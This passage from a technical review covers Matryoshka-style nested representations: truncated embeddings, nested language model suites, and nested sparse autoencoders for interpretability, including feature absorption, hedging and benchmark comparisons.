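Wide gaps between trained lengths are riskier. Kusupati and colleagues trained another ResNet50 at evenly spaced lengths (8, 212, 416 and so on). At 16 entries, which was no longer a trained length and fell in the gap between 8 and 212, it scored 61.1%, compared with 67.9% for the earlier model. At 64 entries it scored 66.4%, compared with 70.2%. The evenly spaced model was also worse at 8 entries, where both models were trained, so the missing losses don't explain the whole difference. At 2,048 entries it was half a percentage point better. As with Babaoglu and colleagues' 4-bit models, these untrained lengths lay between trained ones, so the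 results provide little evidence about prefixes shorter than the shortest trained length.

### How much the training matters

In the ResNet50 table, the advantage of Matryoshka training over SVD depends on the embedding's length. At 8 entries, an ordinary embedding is useless even after SVD. At 256 entries, an eighth of the full length, SVD does as well as Matryoshka training without retraining the network, and at 512 it does slightly better.

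Ordinary text embeddings also lose little quality when moderately shortened. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* describes work by Takeshita and colleagues (2025), who deleted up to half of the entries at random and saw only minor losses in retrieval and classification. Matryoshka training may therefore be only part of the reason that the model in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) kept 99.9% of its search quality at 256 of 768 entries. The model also kept 83.9% at 32 entries, which is harder to explain by the robustness of ordinary embeddings.

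Some models and tasks tolerate truncation much better than others. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), E5-large lost about 13 points when its embeddings were cut to 128 entries, an eighth of their length. Models that take an instruction along with the text did well at classification and clustering with only the first few entries of their embeddings. In retrieval, however, every model got steadily worse as its embeddings got shorter.

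Dang, Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *MIC*, compared SimCSE, an ordinary training method, with Matryoshka training on the same networks. The scores below are for BERT on Banking77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions by topic. The last column shows results for their improved version of Matryoshka training.

| Entries | SimCSE, truncated | Matryoshka | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 35.9 | 46.4 | 59.5 |
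| 64 | 67.8 | 76.8 | 83.1 |
| 256 | 85.8 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| 512 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 89.4 |
| 768 | 89.2 | 88.4 | 89.6 |

Matryoshka training helped a lot at 16 and 64 entries, hardly at all at 256, and slightly hurt performance beyond that. Even at short lengths, it didn't always help. On TweetEval, a set of tasks on social media posts, Matryoshka scored 58.4 at 64 entries, while truncated SimCSE scored 63.3.

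Matryoshka training gives a smaller advantage for binary codes. Hua and Xiao took prefixes of existing embeddings and kept only the sign of each entry. At 256 bits, BGE, a text model without Matryoshka training, retained 77% of its full-precision score, and two Matryoshka models retained 79% and 80%. At 64 bits, BGE retained 25% and the other two about 31%. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in their training data, but it suggests that Matryoshka training alone does not prepare an embedding for every kind of compression.

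Training embeddings to work at several lengths seems to help mainly when they are cut to less than about an eighth or a quarter of their original length. For smaller cuts, principal components or plain truncation may be enough.

### Sparse codes as a rival

Matryoshka training has to change the network itself. When Kusupati and colleagues froze a finished ResNet50 and trained only new classifiers on prefixes of its embeddings, accuracy with the first 8 entries was 5%. Unfreezing the last group of layers raised it to 60%, still short of the 66.6% from full training.

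*Beyond Matryoshka* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training a TopK sparse autoencoder on the network's finished embeddings, without changing the network. Users shorten the code by lowering the number of active latents. The training loss combines reconstruction error with a contrastive term, which pushes the codes of different inputs apart. On ImageNet, training took about half an hour on one GPU. The paper reports that, with equal compute at search time, these codes outperform Matryoshka embeddings by 9% in ImageNet classification, 15% in text retrieval and 7% in retrieval between images and captions.

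Comparing the methods at equal compute favors the sparse code, because it treats eight active latents as equivalent to eight dense entries even though the sparse code must also record which latents are active. With 8,192 latents, each active latent's index takes 13 bits, so at 16 bits per value the sparse code needs 232 bits and the dense prefix needs 128. Wen and colleagues also say that Matryoshka training lowers full-length ImageNet accuracy by about 5%, whereas in the original ResNet50 experiment accuracy was 76.80% with it and 76.87% without. Their case is strongest when someone already has a good embedding model and lacks the resources to retrain it.

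### Conflicts, redundancy and weak prefixes

The early entries have to serve every length, and the best values for a short prefix may be wrong for the full vector. In *SMEC*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trace part of this conflict to the size of the training updates. For losses based on similarity between embeddings, they derive that the gradient from a loss at length d is proportional to 1/δ(d)², where δ(d) generally grows with d. The losses on short prefixes therefore dominate the updates to the weights that all lengths share.

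Their remedy is to train one halving at a time and freeze the weights for each length before starting the next. They also learn which entries to keep during training, and add difficult examples from earlier batches. With OpenAI embeddings cut to 128 entries, the combined method scored 1.9 points higher in retrieval than Matryoshka-Adaptor, an earlier method for adding nesting to finished embeddings. With the LLM2Vec model, the gain was 1.1 points. But when Hua and Xiao trained lengths one after another, their 128-bit score fell from 0.500 to 0.486.

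Binary codes make the conflict worse, because an update either flips a bit or leaves it unchanged. Hua and Xiao compared two ways of training codes that work at 64, 128 and 256 bits. The simpler method trains all three lengths together from the start. The other trains the 256-bit code alone, freezes it, and then adds a small network that rearranges the information so that the shorter prefixes work. This network is penalized for changing the full code's rankings. On document collections not used in training, the second method averaged 0.553 at 256 bits, compared with 0.538 for joint training, and 0.499 at 128 bits, compared with 0.487. The two methods were about equal at 64 bits. On the collection used for training, joint training was slightly ahead at every length.

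Short prefixes can also be weak because their entries repeat each other or later entries. Dang and colleagues penalize prefix entries that correlate too strongly with the remaining ones. A second penalty spreads the variance evenly within the prefix and pushes the embeddings of different texts apart. On Banking77, this raised the 16-entry score by 13 points for BERT, as the table shows, but by only 3.5 for the smaller TinyBERT. On TweetEval, BERT gained only 0.2 points. In *MIPIC*, Phung, Vu and colleagues (2026) instead train each prefix to reproduce the relations between tokens in the full vector, and they too report the largest improvements under severe truncation.

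### Nested language models

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Matryoshka Language Model Suites*, nest whole language models with 500 million, 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. The smallest is an ordinary model of 24 layers. The middle model rescales the smallest model's output, joins it to some new input entries and passes the result through 10 wider layers. The largest adds 5 still wider layers. Each model contains all the layers of the smaller ones but has its own final step, which turns a vector into next-token predictions. Stopping early saves real computation, unlike shortening an embedding.

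Each model has its own next-token loss. The two smaller ones also learn to match the largest model's predictions, which take no extra compute to obtain because the same pass through the network produces all three sets. The suite has 3.2 billion parameters, compared with 5.2 billion for three separate models, and took 36% less compute to train on the same 35 billion tokens.

| Size | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, nested | Perplexity, separate | Perplexity, nested |
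|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500M | 47.0 | 46.5 | 2.263 | 2.265 |
| 1.5B | 52.4 | 52.2 | 2.139 | 2.121 |
| 3B | 53.5 | 53.3 | 2.097 | 2.067 |

Accuracy is averaged over seven multiple-choice benchmarks, and per-byte perplexity is averaged over five collections of text unlike the training data. On held-out text from the training source, the nested models' perplexity was within 1.4% of the separate models' at every size. When Godey and Artzi gave the separate models only as much compute as the nested suite, the nested models were more accurate at all three sizes, by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

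The nested models also predicted the same most likely next token more often than separately trained models did. The difference was largest for the 1.5-billion and 3-billion models, where agreement was 5.7% higher than for the separately trained pair. Shared layers and training on the largest model's predictions both contribute to this. Higher agreement makes a small model a better stand-in for a large one but less useful as an independent check, since the two are more likely to share mistakes.

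## Nested feature dictionaries

A long Matryoshka embedding contains the short one as its first entries. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained separately at different widths are not nested this way, and a wide SAE may lack general concepts that a narrow one has. Researchers developed nested dictionaries mainly to prevent this loss. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether the inner dictionaries also work well on their own.

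### How a wider dictionary can lose general concepts

SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. When more latents are available, an SAE can often reconstruct an input equally well with fewer, more specialized ones. Bussmann and colleagues describe three ways this distorts a dictionary.

In feature splitting, several specific latents replace a general one. A narrow SAE may have one latent for punctuation marks, while a wider SAE has separate latents for periods, commas and question marks and none for punctuation in general. The direction of each specific latent still includes a component for punctuation, but the list of active latents doesn't show this. Leask and others, cited by Bussmann and colleagues, doubled an SAE's width and found that only about a third of the larger SAE's latents represented new concepts. The rest resembled concepts from the smaller SAE,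 expressed with fewer active latents.

Feature absorption is harder to notice because the general latent remains, but with gaps. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, latent 65 fires on female words such as "she", "her", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, latent 66 looks much the same but doesn't fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which have their own latents. An analyst who labelled latent 66 "female words" could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

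Feature composition merges independent features that occur together into a single latent. Suppose a model sees shapes in ten colours and ten forms. Twenty latents, one for each colour and one for each form, can describe any shape with two active. A hundred latents, one for each combination such as "red triangle", need only one active, so a sparsity penalty favours them once the dictionary is wide enough. No latent then stands for red, even if the model itself represents colour and form separately.

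Chanin and co-authors, who introduced absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024), measure splitting and absorption with a spelling task. They train a probe on the raw activations to detect tokens that start with a given letter, such as L, and then look for latents that detect the same thing. If adding one more latent raises the detection score by more than a set threshold, they count the feature as split. In one comparison, this happened for L but not for N. They count absorption when the chosen latents don't activate on a token that starts with L and a latent specific to that token supplies the missing first-letter information. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents.

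### A parent, a child and a merged latent

A small example shows why sparsity encourages absorption and how a second loss can prevent it. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors. The parent p stands for "female word". The child c stands for "Lily" and never appears without its parent. The activation is p for "she" and p + c for "Lily".

A dictionary with one latent for p and one for c reconstructs both words exactly, but "Lily" needs two active latents. If the second latent points along p + c instead, it can reconstruct "Lily" by itself. The parent latent must then be inactive on "Lily", because otherwise the reconstruction would contain p twice. The error is still zero with one fewer active latent, so a sparsity penalty favours the merged version.

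Suppose the training program also scores a reconstruction from the parent latent alone. If the parent does not fire on "Lily", the reconstruction lacks all of p + c, and the error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. If the parent fires at strength 1, the reconstruction lacks only c, and the error is 1.

| Dictionary | Active latents on "Lily" | Error with both latents | Error with the parent only |
|---|---|---|---|
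| p and c | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| p and merged p + c | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The encoder computes each latent's strength only once, so if the parent fires for the short reconstruction, it also fires for the long one. The second latent then only has to add c.

The extra loss does not always prevent absorption. If each of the two losses also includes a penalty of λ per active latent, the total loss on "Lily" is 1 + 3λ with separate latents and 2 + λ with the merged version, so merging still gives the lower loss when λ is above ½. The extra loss must also come from a prefix that ends between the parent and the child. If both latents belong to the same group, every loss includes both or neither, and nothing discourages absorption. Training can also tilt the parent latent towards c, because this lowers the average error of the short reconstruction. This distortion is called feature hedging.

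### The nested objective

Noa Nabeshima and a team around Bart Bussmann each turned this idea into a training method in late 2024, and then wrote a joint paper. Peter and Søgaard developed their own version at about the same time. In Bussmann and colleagues' version, training has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a set M of nested widths, the largest of which is the full dictionary.
2. The encoder computes the strength of every latent once and sets all but the strongest to zero.
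3. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first group of latents, then adds the next group's contribution, and so on. The program records the error after each group.
4. The program adds up the errors and updates the encoder and decoder.

The loss for an activation x is

L = Σ ‖x − (D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ + b)‖² + α · L_aux, summed over m in M

where z₁:ₘ holds the strengths of the first m latents and D₁:ₘ their directions. The auxiliary term L_aux revives latents that have stopped firing. As in Matryoshka embeddings, the earliest entries count towards every loss, so general latents that help on many inputs tend to end up in the first group.

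For language models, the team selects latents with BatchTopK, which fixes the average number active per token across a batch rather than the number for each token. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection. Whether a latent fires then doesn't depend on the others, so a user can delete the later groups without changing when the earlier latents fire. Peter and Søgaard instead use TopK and select the strongest latents separately within each prefix.

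The widths can be fixed in advance or drawn at random for each batch. Random widths have the advantage that a boundary can fall between any parent and child. But in Bussmann and colleagues' tests, random widths did about as well as fixed ones overall and slightly worse on probing. Peter and Søgaard found that random widths improved their SAE, though their fixed version had only three widths, which may have left more room for improvement.

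The number of widths and their weights also matter. With three widths instead of five, Bussmann and colleagues' SAE preserved the language model's predictions better but had more absorption. With ten, it had slightly less absorption but preserved predictions much less well and had much worse interpretability scores. Giving more weight to the wider reconstructions raised prediction quality to that of an ordinary SAE but also increased absorption. These settings seem to control how much the dictionary differs from an ordinary one. But the effects of small changes may be hard to detect. When Chanin compared nested SAEs with one to four levels, the variants differed reliably on only 7 of 34 measures.

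Bussmann and colleagues report that nesting with five widths lengthens training by about half. Peter and Søgaard report that each training step took about 1.25 times as long with three widths.

### Results with the full dictionary

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data whose true features were known. They arranged 20 on-off features in a tree, so that each could appear only if its parent did, and gave each one its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. They then trained an ordinary SAE and a nested one, each with 20 latents. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE stopped firing whenever a child feature was present, while those in the nested SAE kept firing, and the nested SAE's learned directions matched the true ones, with only slight overlap. This confirms the mechanism under favourable conditions, since the researchers built the data to produce absorption and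 gave each SAE exactly as many latents as there were features.

The four-layer children's-story model was a less artificial test. The team trained ordinary SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents at several points in the model and traced how concepts split as the width grew. A nested SAE with 25,000 latents had a general latent for female words that still fired on "Lily" and "Sue", as well as separate latents for those names. This example shows that a wide dictionary can keep both general and specific latents, but it was hand-picked, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

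The main experiment used Google's language model Gemma-2-2B. The team trained nested SAEs with 65,536 latents and inner widths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 on 500 million tokens, and compared them with six other designs at several counts of active latents. The results below are for an average of 40 active latents.

| Measure | Nested | Ordinary BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
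| Absorption rate, first-letter task | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

Nested dictionaries reconstruct activations slightly worse, as expected, because nesting discourages absorption, which is an efficient way to reconstruct activations with few active latents. With more active latents, the language model predicted text about equally well from nested and non-nested reconstructions. Automated interpretability scores were also similar.

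To check for composition, the team trained a second, smaller SAE on the latents' directions. A small dictionary can reconstruct many latents if they are built from shared components. For a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents, the smaller SAE explained 55% of the variance among the ordinary SAE's latent directions and 42% among the nested SAE's. The gap grew with SAE width because sharing increased in ordinary SAEs and stayed roughly constant in nested ones.

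Nested SAEs also did well in probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a labelled property. On 35 tasks involving professions, sentiment, language, code and news, they beat ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at every number of active latents, and they beat all other designs when that number was low.

Apart from absorption, nested SAEs showed their clearest advantage in concept erasure, where they scored considerably higher than the other designs on both of the team's tests. The first, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as a set in which all the nurses are women. The tester deletes the latents most closely tied to gender and checks whether the classifier then identifies professions more accurately. In the second, targeted probe perturbation, the tester deletes the latents for one class and checks whether only the probe for that class gets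 worse.

### Checks on these results

*SAEBench* covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. With 40 to 200 active latents, nested SAEs scored best on five of its eight measures, namely absorption, probing, the two erasure measures and RAVEL. RAVEL tests whether someone can edit one fact in a model without disturbing a related one. For example, an edit should change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for the language Parisians speak as French. Above 200 active latents, nested SAEs often lost their lead. The benchmark is not fully independent evidence, since Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both papers and Bussmann and colleagues used the benchmark's own SAEs for comparison.

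The best argument for nesting is probably the benchmark's results on dictionary width. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, but only slightly for nested SAEs. Scores for removing spurious correlations fell for most designs but generally rose for nested ones. Nested SAEs did not have this advantage on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. The benchmark's creators suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for these tests. Bussmann and colleagues also found no clear benefit on models trained only on chess or Othello games, where researchers know which features to look for.

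Chanin's audit of the benchmark undermines the erasure results in particular. When the test deleted 500 latents, both erasure scores fell as SAEs trained longer, which would mean training makes an SAE worse. On artificial data with known features, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends dropping both measures. The audit did not cover absorption, where the difference is much too large to be noise. But absorption scores come from a single spelling task, and other kinds of parent and child features may behave differently.

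Tests on artificial data could settle whether nested SAEs find the right features, but the two available comparisons conflict. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features, mostly arranged in trees, and trained SAEs of five designs with 4,096 latents each. The nested SAEs had the most accurate directions, and their latents detected the true features best, even though their reconstruction was poor. Performance fell when few latents were active, apparently because some latents never fired.

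Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on the same benchmark and got the reverse ranking. The table shows the average similarity between true and learned directions, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Design | 20 active latents | 100 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Nested | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but this doesn't explain why their nested SAEs beat BatchTopK while Korznikov and colleagues' did not. The settings may explain the difference. The artificial model has about 34 active features per input, so an active count of 100 is three times too high, and 20 may be low enough to leave many nested latents unused. Korznikov and colleagues also took their training settings from an earlier experiment instead of tuning them for this benchmark. The advantage of nesting seems to depend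 at least on a suitable active count.

Outside benchmarks, nesting has not guaranteed readable latents. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) describes a nested SAE with 16,384 latents trained on MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports. In an automated detection test, only 288 latents (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 46% scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. Even among the 61 best, seven descriptions seemed to repeat others, and two latents were both labelled "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm".

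Bouzid and colleagues did not score an ordinary SAE for comparison, so the low scores may have little to do with nesting. The language model that described the latents also saw only text, although MAIRA-2 reads images. Still, the repeated labels fit a warning in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that latents within a single prefix can remain redundant, composed or hard to interpret. The nested losses do not penalize latents in the same group for being similar. Despite such problems, Google DeepMind used a Matryoshka loss in Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026).

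### Prefixes as smaller dictionaries

All the Gemma-2-2B scores above are for nested SAEs with every latent in use. To test the prefixes alone, Bussmann and colleagues trained a nested SAE with 36,864 latents and compared each of its five prefixes with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE matched in width and average number of active latents.

| Latents kept | Average active count |
|---|---|
| 2,304 | 22 |
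| 4,608 | 25 |
| 9,216 | 27 |
| 18,432 | 29 |
| 36,864 | 32 |

The ordinary SAEs explained more of the variance. They also preserved the language model's predictions better, but this advantage shrank as the prefixes grew, so short prefixes compared worst with separately trained SAEs. But in Kusupati and colleagues' image embeddings, the shortest prefixes did better than models trained for those lengths.

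A shorter prefix gives an analyst far fewer latents to label and learn, but not many fewer to read on each token. Cutting the dictionary to a sixteenth of its width reduces the number of active latents per token by less than a third, because the early latents fire far more often than the late ones.

### Sorting and cutting an ordinary SAE

Peter and Søgaard asked whether nested training is necessary at all, since an ordinary SAE may already contain a good smaller dictionary in scrambled order. They measured how unevenly its latents contribute, using TopK SAEs of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents trained on Gemma-2-2B. When they ranked latents by mean squared strength, importance roughly followed a power law:

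importance of the latent at rank r ∝ r^(−a), with a between 1.03 and 1.27

With a = 1.1, the latent ranked 1,000th is about 1/2,000 as important as the first, and the top quarter of a 65,536-latent dictionary accounts for about 93% of the total importance. The fit is approximate (R² between 0.74 and 0.86), and importance falls faster than the formula predicts among the lowest-ranked latents. How often latents fire follows a similar curve.

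The order of latents in an ordinary SAE is arbitrary. Anyone can rearrange them without changing the output, as long as each latent keeps its own encoder row and decoder direction. Peter and Søgaard's method therefore requires no retraining:

1. Run the SAE on sample text and record each latent's mean squared strength.
2. Sort the latents from highest to lowest.
3. Keep the first G latents and reduce the active count in proportion.

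The three-latent toy SAE from the start of the report shows the benefit of sorting. The latents' mean squared strengths over inputs A and B are 3.92, 0.32 and 1.62. Keeping the first two latents in their original order gave an FVU of 0.33. Sorting by these values moves the third latent, the only one that fires on input B, into second place, so keeping the first two gives an FVU of 0.09. In Peter and Søgaard's experiments, sorting by mean squared strength also gave consistently better reconstructions than sorting by frequency.

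They then compared this method with a nested SAE of 65,536 latents, with inner widths of 16,384 and 32,768. Besides FVU and language-model loss, they measured similarity structure by calculating the distances between every pair of activations and between every pair of reconstructions, then correlating the two sets. A high correlation means that inputs the model represents as similar remain similar after reconstruction.

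The nested SAE did better than the sorted ordinary SAE on all three measures at every width tested. At full width, it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE. Sorting the nested SAE's latents improved its shortened versions further, which suggests that training at three widths had ordered them only roughly.

When Peter and Søgaard cut both SAEs from 65,536 latents to 16,384, each outperformed an ordinary SAE trained with 16,384. This conflicts with Bussmann and colleagues' finding that separately trained SAEs explain more variance than prefixes. The comparison also favours the larger SAEs, because every SAE saw the same 50 million tokens and a wider one uses more compute per token. That extra compute matters when choosing which SAE to train, but not when a large one is already available.

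### Does splitting explain why deep cuts work less well?

Large cuts worked less well than small ones. At 16,384 latents, the best results came from sorting and cutting a 32,768-latent SAE, not one with 65,536. Peter and Søgaard attribute this to feature splitting. A narrow SAE might cover all punctuation with one latent. If a wide SAE has split that latent, a cut may keep the latents for commas and periods but drop the only one for question marks. A wider SAE has probably split its features further, so it would lose more in a cut to the same size.

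This explanation is plausible, but Peter and Søgaard did not measure how much splitting their SAEs had. One of their results also suggests that the explanation is incomplete. The nested SAE, cut to 16,384 latents, also did worse than the sorted 32,768-latent SAE. Its training had included a loss at exactly that width, and nested training greatly reduced splitting in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments. If splitting were the whole problem, the nested SAE should have largely avoided it.

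Two other causes could contribute. The widest SAEs may have needed more training, since they were trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth of what Bussmann and colleagues used for Gemma-2-2B. The early latents of a nested SAE are also used in the wider reconstructions, which creates the same conflict as in Matryoshka embeddings. Peter and Søgaard propose merging split latents before a cut. If this restored most of the lost quality, it would be good evidence for their explanation.

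### Better reconstruction or clearer latents

Peter and Søgaard conclude that nested SAEs reconstruct better, but ordinary SAEs that have been cut are more interpretable. They scored interpretability by running the simulation test with Llama 3.1 70B and correlating its predictions with the latents' true strengths. The nested SAE scored lower than an ordinary TopK SAE, though about as high as comparable SAEs from Google's first Gemma Scope collection. It also did slightly worse on fuzzing.

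The nested SAE's latents had an average correlation of 0.74 in the innermost dictionary and 0.57 in the outermost. If these are averages over the first 16,384 latents and all 65,536, the latents outside the innermost dictionary average about 0.51. Peter and Søgaard suggest that the nested loss puts the most meaningful features first.

They did not score the cut version of the ordinary SAE because, they argued, sorting changes only the order of latents. But cutting, unlike sorting, changes which latents the average includes. A sort by mean squared strength favours latents that fire often, and Zhang and Wang found that the most frequent latents tend to be the least interpretable. A cut can also change when the remaining latents of a TopK SAE fire, so an explanation written for the full dictionary may no longer fit.

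At 16,384 latents, the nested prefix scores 0.74, but the score of the latents that survive in the cut SAE is unknown, so the experiment does not show that the cut SAE is more interpretable at that size. It does support a trade-off at full width, though the evidence there is mixed, since Bussmann and colleagues found nested and ordinary BatchTopK SAEs about equally interpretable in a test of 1,000 latents. If Peter and Søgaard's scores are representative, the least interpretable nested latents are mostly the late, specific ones, which a user discards by keeping only a short prefix.

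## How nesting distorts features, and proposed repairs

Nested training discourages gaps in general latents by making each prefix reconstruct the whole activation on its own. But a short prefix lacks latents for most of the activation's features, so training mixes parts of those features into the latents the prefix does have.

### A small calculation

The following illustration continues the toy case of a parent p ("female word") and a child c ("Lily"). Suppose the child is present in a share q of the inputs that contain the parent. The prefix holds only the parent latent, which fires at strength 1 on all these inputs and adds a direction d to the reconstruction. The prefix's average error is

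(1 − q)‖p − d‖² + q‖p + c − d‖²

The error is smallest when d is the average of the activations, p + qc. For q = 0.3, the error is 0.30 with the pure direction p and 0.21 with p + 0.3c. But with p + 0.3c, the latent adds some "Lily" to the reconstruction of "she".

The loss on the full dictionary limits this mixing. On "Lily", the child latent can supply whatever part of c is still missing. On "she", the child latent doesn't fire, so nothing removes the unwanted part. If the parent's direction is p + εc, the full dictionary's error is therefore (1 − q)ε². With a weight of b on the prefix loss and 1 on the full loss, training minimizes

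b[(1 − q)ε² + q(1 − ε)²] + (1 − q)ε²

and the minimum is at

ε = bq/(b + 1 − q)

For q = 0.3, this gives:

| Prefix weight b | Contamination ε | Prefix error | Full-dictionary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.259 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.225 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.212 | 0.046 |
| Prefix loss only | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.063 |

In an SAE with several equally weighted widths, b is the number of prefixes that contain the parent but not the child, divided by the number that contain both. With five widths and the parent in the first group, b is 1/4 if the child is in the second group and 4 if it is in the last. The parent latent therefore picks up more of the child's feature when the child's latent comes much later. With several children, the parent picks up a little of each, so the latent for one child, "Lily", has to subtract what the parent picked up from another,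 "Sue".

The illustration has no sparsity penalty and assumes that the parent always fires, so it can't show absorption. It's also debatable whether the blend is a mistake, because the direction p + qc is the average female word in the data, which is arguably what a general latent should represent. But the amount of "Lily" in the blend depends on how often the name appears in the training text and where the designer put the prefix boundaries, neither of which is evidence of how the language model represents female words.

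### Hedging in narrow dictionaries, absorption in wide ones

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this problem in *Feature Hedging* (2025) and studied it in both ordinary and nested SAEs. Hedging occurs when an SAE has a latent for one of two correlated features but no room for the other. Training then mixes part of the missing feature into that latent because doing so lowers the squared error. The table gives their comparison of hedging with absorption.

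| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction loss | Sparsity penalty or limit |
| Features with their own latent | One of the two | Both |
| Relation between the features | Any correlation | One occurs only with the other |
| Effect on the general latent | Encoder and decoder both shift | Encoder changes, decoder stays the same |
| Worse in | Narrow dictionaries | Wide dictionaries |

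Widening a dictionary reduces hedging because missing features get their own latents, and the general latent no longer represents them too. But a wider dictionary also allows more absorption. Training a narrower SAE to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. A nested SAE contains both narrow and wide dictionaries, and hedging occurs in the narrow inner ones.

Chanin and colleagues' simplest experiments used two features and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature was present on a quarter of inputs, and the researchers varied how the second depended on it:

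- With independent features, the latent learned only the first. The decoder's constant offset picked up the second at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency.
- When the second feature appeared on 20% of the inputs with the first and never alone, the latent's second component was about a quarter the size of its first. The calculation above gives 0.20 for this case, or 0.24 if the latent's strength can vary between inputs. A higher sparsity penalty didn't help, because the mixture doesn't make the latent fire more often.
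- When the second feature appeared on 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of those without it, the latent hedged under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one.
- When these two rates were reversed, the latent learned a negative amount of the second feature, and a higher penalty again made no difference.

With two latents, the SAE recovered both features exactly in the last two cases. Hedging therefore requires both correlation and a dictionary that is too small, at least in this toy setting.

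The true features of a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents and trained it on another 250 million. They also trained a copy without the new latents on the same extra tokens. If an old latent had absorbed part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent. To compute a score called the hedging degree, they took the difference between each old latent's direction in the two SAEs, measured how much of it lay along the new latents, and subtracted the amount that lay along 64 random directions.

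On Gemma-2-2B, the score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, though it remained above zero even at 65,536. The number of active latents mattered much less than width. In one example, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use for stylesheets and other linked files. The old latent seems to represent a parent feature, and to have included part of the child feature's direction until the child had its own latent.

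The random directions may be too easy a baseline, though, because latents probably drift mostly within the part of activation space where the data vary most, and the new latents lie there too. Some of the measured change could be ordinary drift, so the trend with width is more convincing than the finding that no SAE reached zero.

### Giving the prefixes different weights

Hedging adds a positive amount of each child to the parent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative amount. Chanin and colleagues therefore proposed balancing the two by giving each prefix its own weight:

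L = Σ βₘ (‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + λSₘ) + α · L_aux, summed over m in M

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, Sₘ is their sparsity penalty, and βₘ is the weight. Setting every βₘ to 1 gives the standard nested SAE, and setting all but the outermost to zero gives an ordinary SAE.

They first tried this on a parent with three children, each present on 15% of the parent's inputs. With an inner weight of 0.25, the SAE's latents matched the true features almost perfectly. The researchers started the SAE at the correct solution, so this test shows that a good balance exists, but not that training would find it.

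The balance is harder to achieve when children differ in frequency. With children present on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, the best single weight was about 0.17, but the parent latent still contained some of the most common child and had slightly absorbed the rarest. This may be because a weight low enough for the most common child leaves almost no hedging to offset absorption of the rarest. At b = 0.17, the formula above gives contaminations of roughly 0.003, 0.04 and 0.13 for the three children. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent, but didn't test this.

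For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers trained SAEs with five widths from 128 to 32,768 and made each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next one's. A multiple of 0.75 gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. Over ten training runs per setting, SAEs with this multiple did better than both ordinary and standard nested SAEs on probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and still scored well on absorption. Larger multiples did better on spurious correlation removal, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

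Chanin's audit raised doubts about both erasure tests, so the disagreement between them may not mean much. The probing and splitting results are better evidence for moderate weights. The best weights presumably depend on the model and the widths, so a designer would have to search for them again whenever either changes.

### Tests with known features

*SynthSAEBench* is a tougher test because its data have four times as many features as its standard SAEs have latents, and many of those features are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared designs and found that nested SAEs still detected features best. On these data, nesting seems to have helped more by avoiding absorption than it hurt by increasing hedging, but this is uncertain because Korznikov and colleagues found a contrary ranking.

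The best nested SAEs reached an average F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of true occurrences it catches. Probes trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.97, so the information was in the activations and a simple linear readout could recover it. When the researchers made features more strongly correlated, the other SAE designs explained more variance, but their F1 fell slightly. Hedging would produce this pattern, because mixing a correlated feature into a latent reduces error but makes the latent a worse detector.

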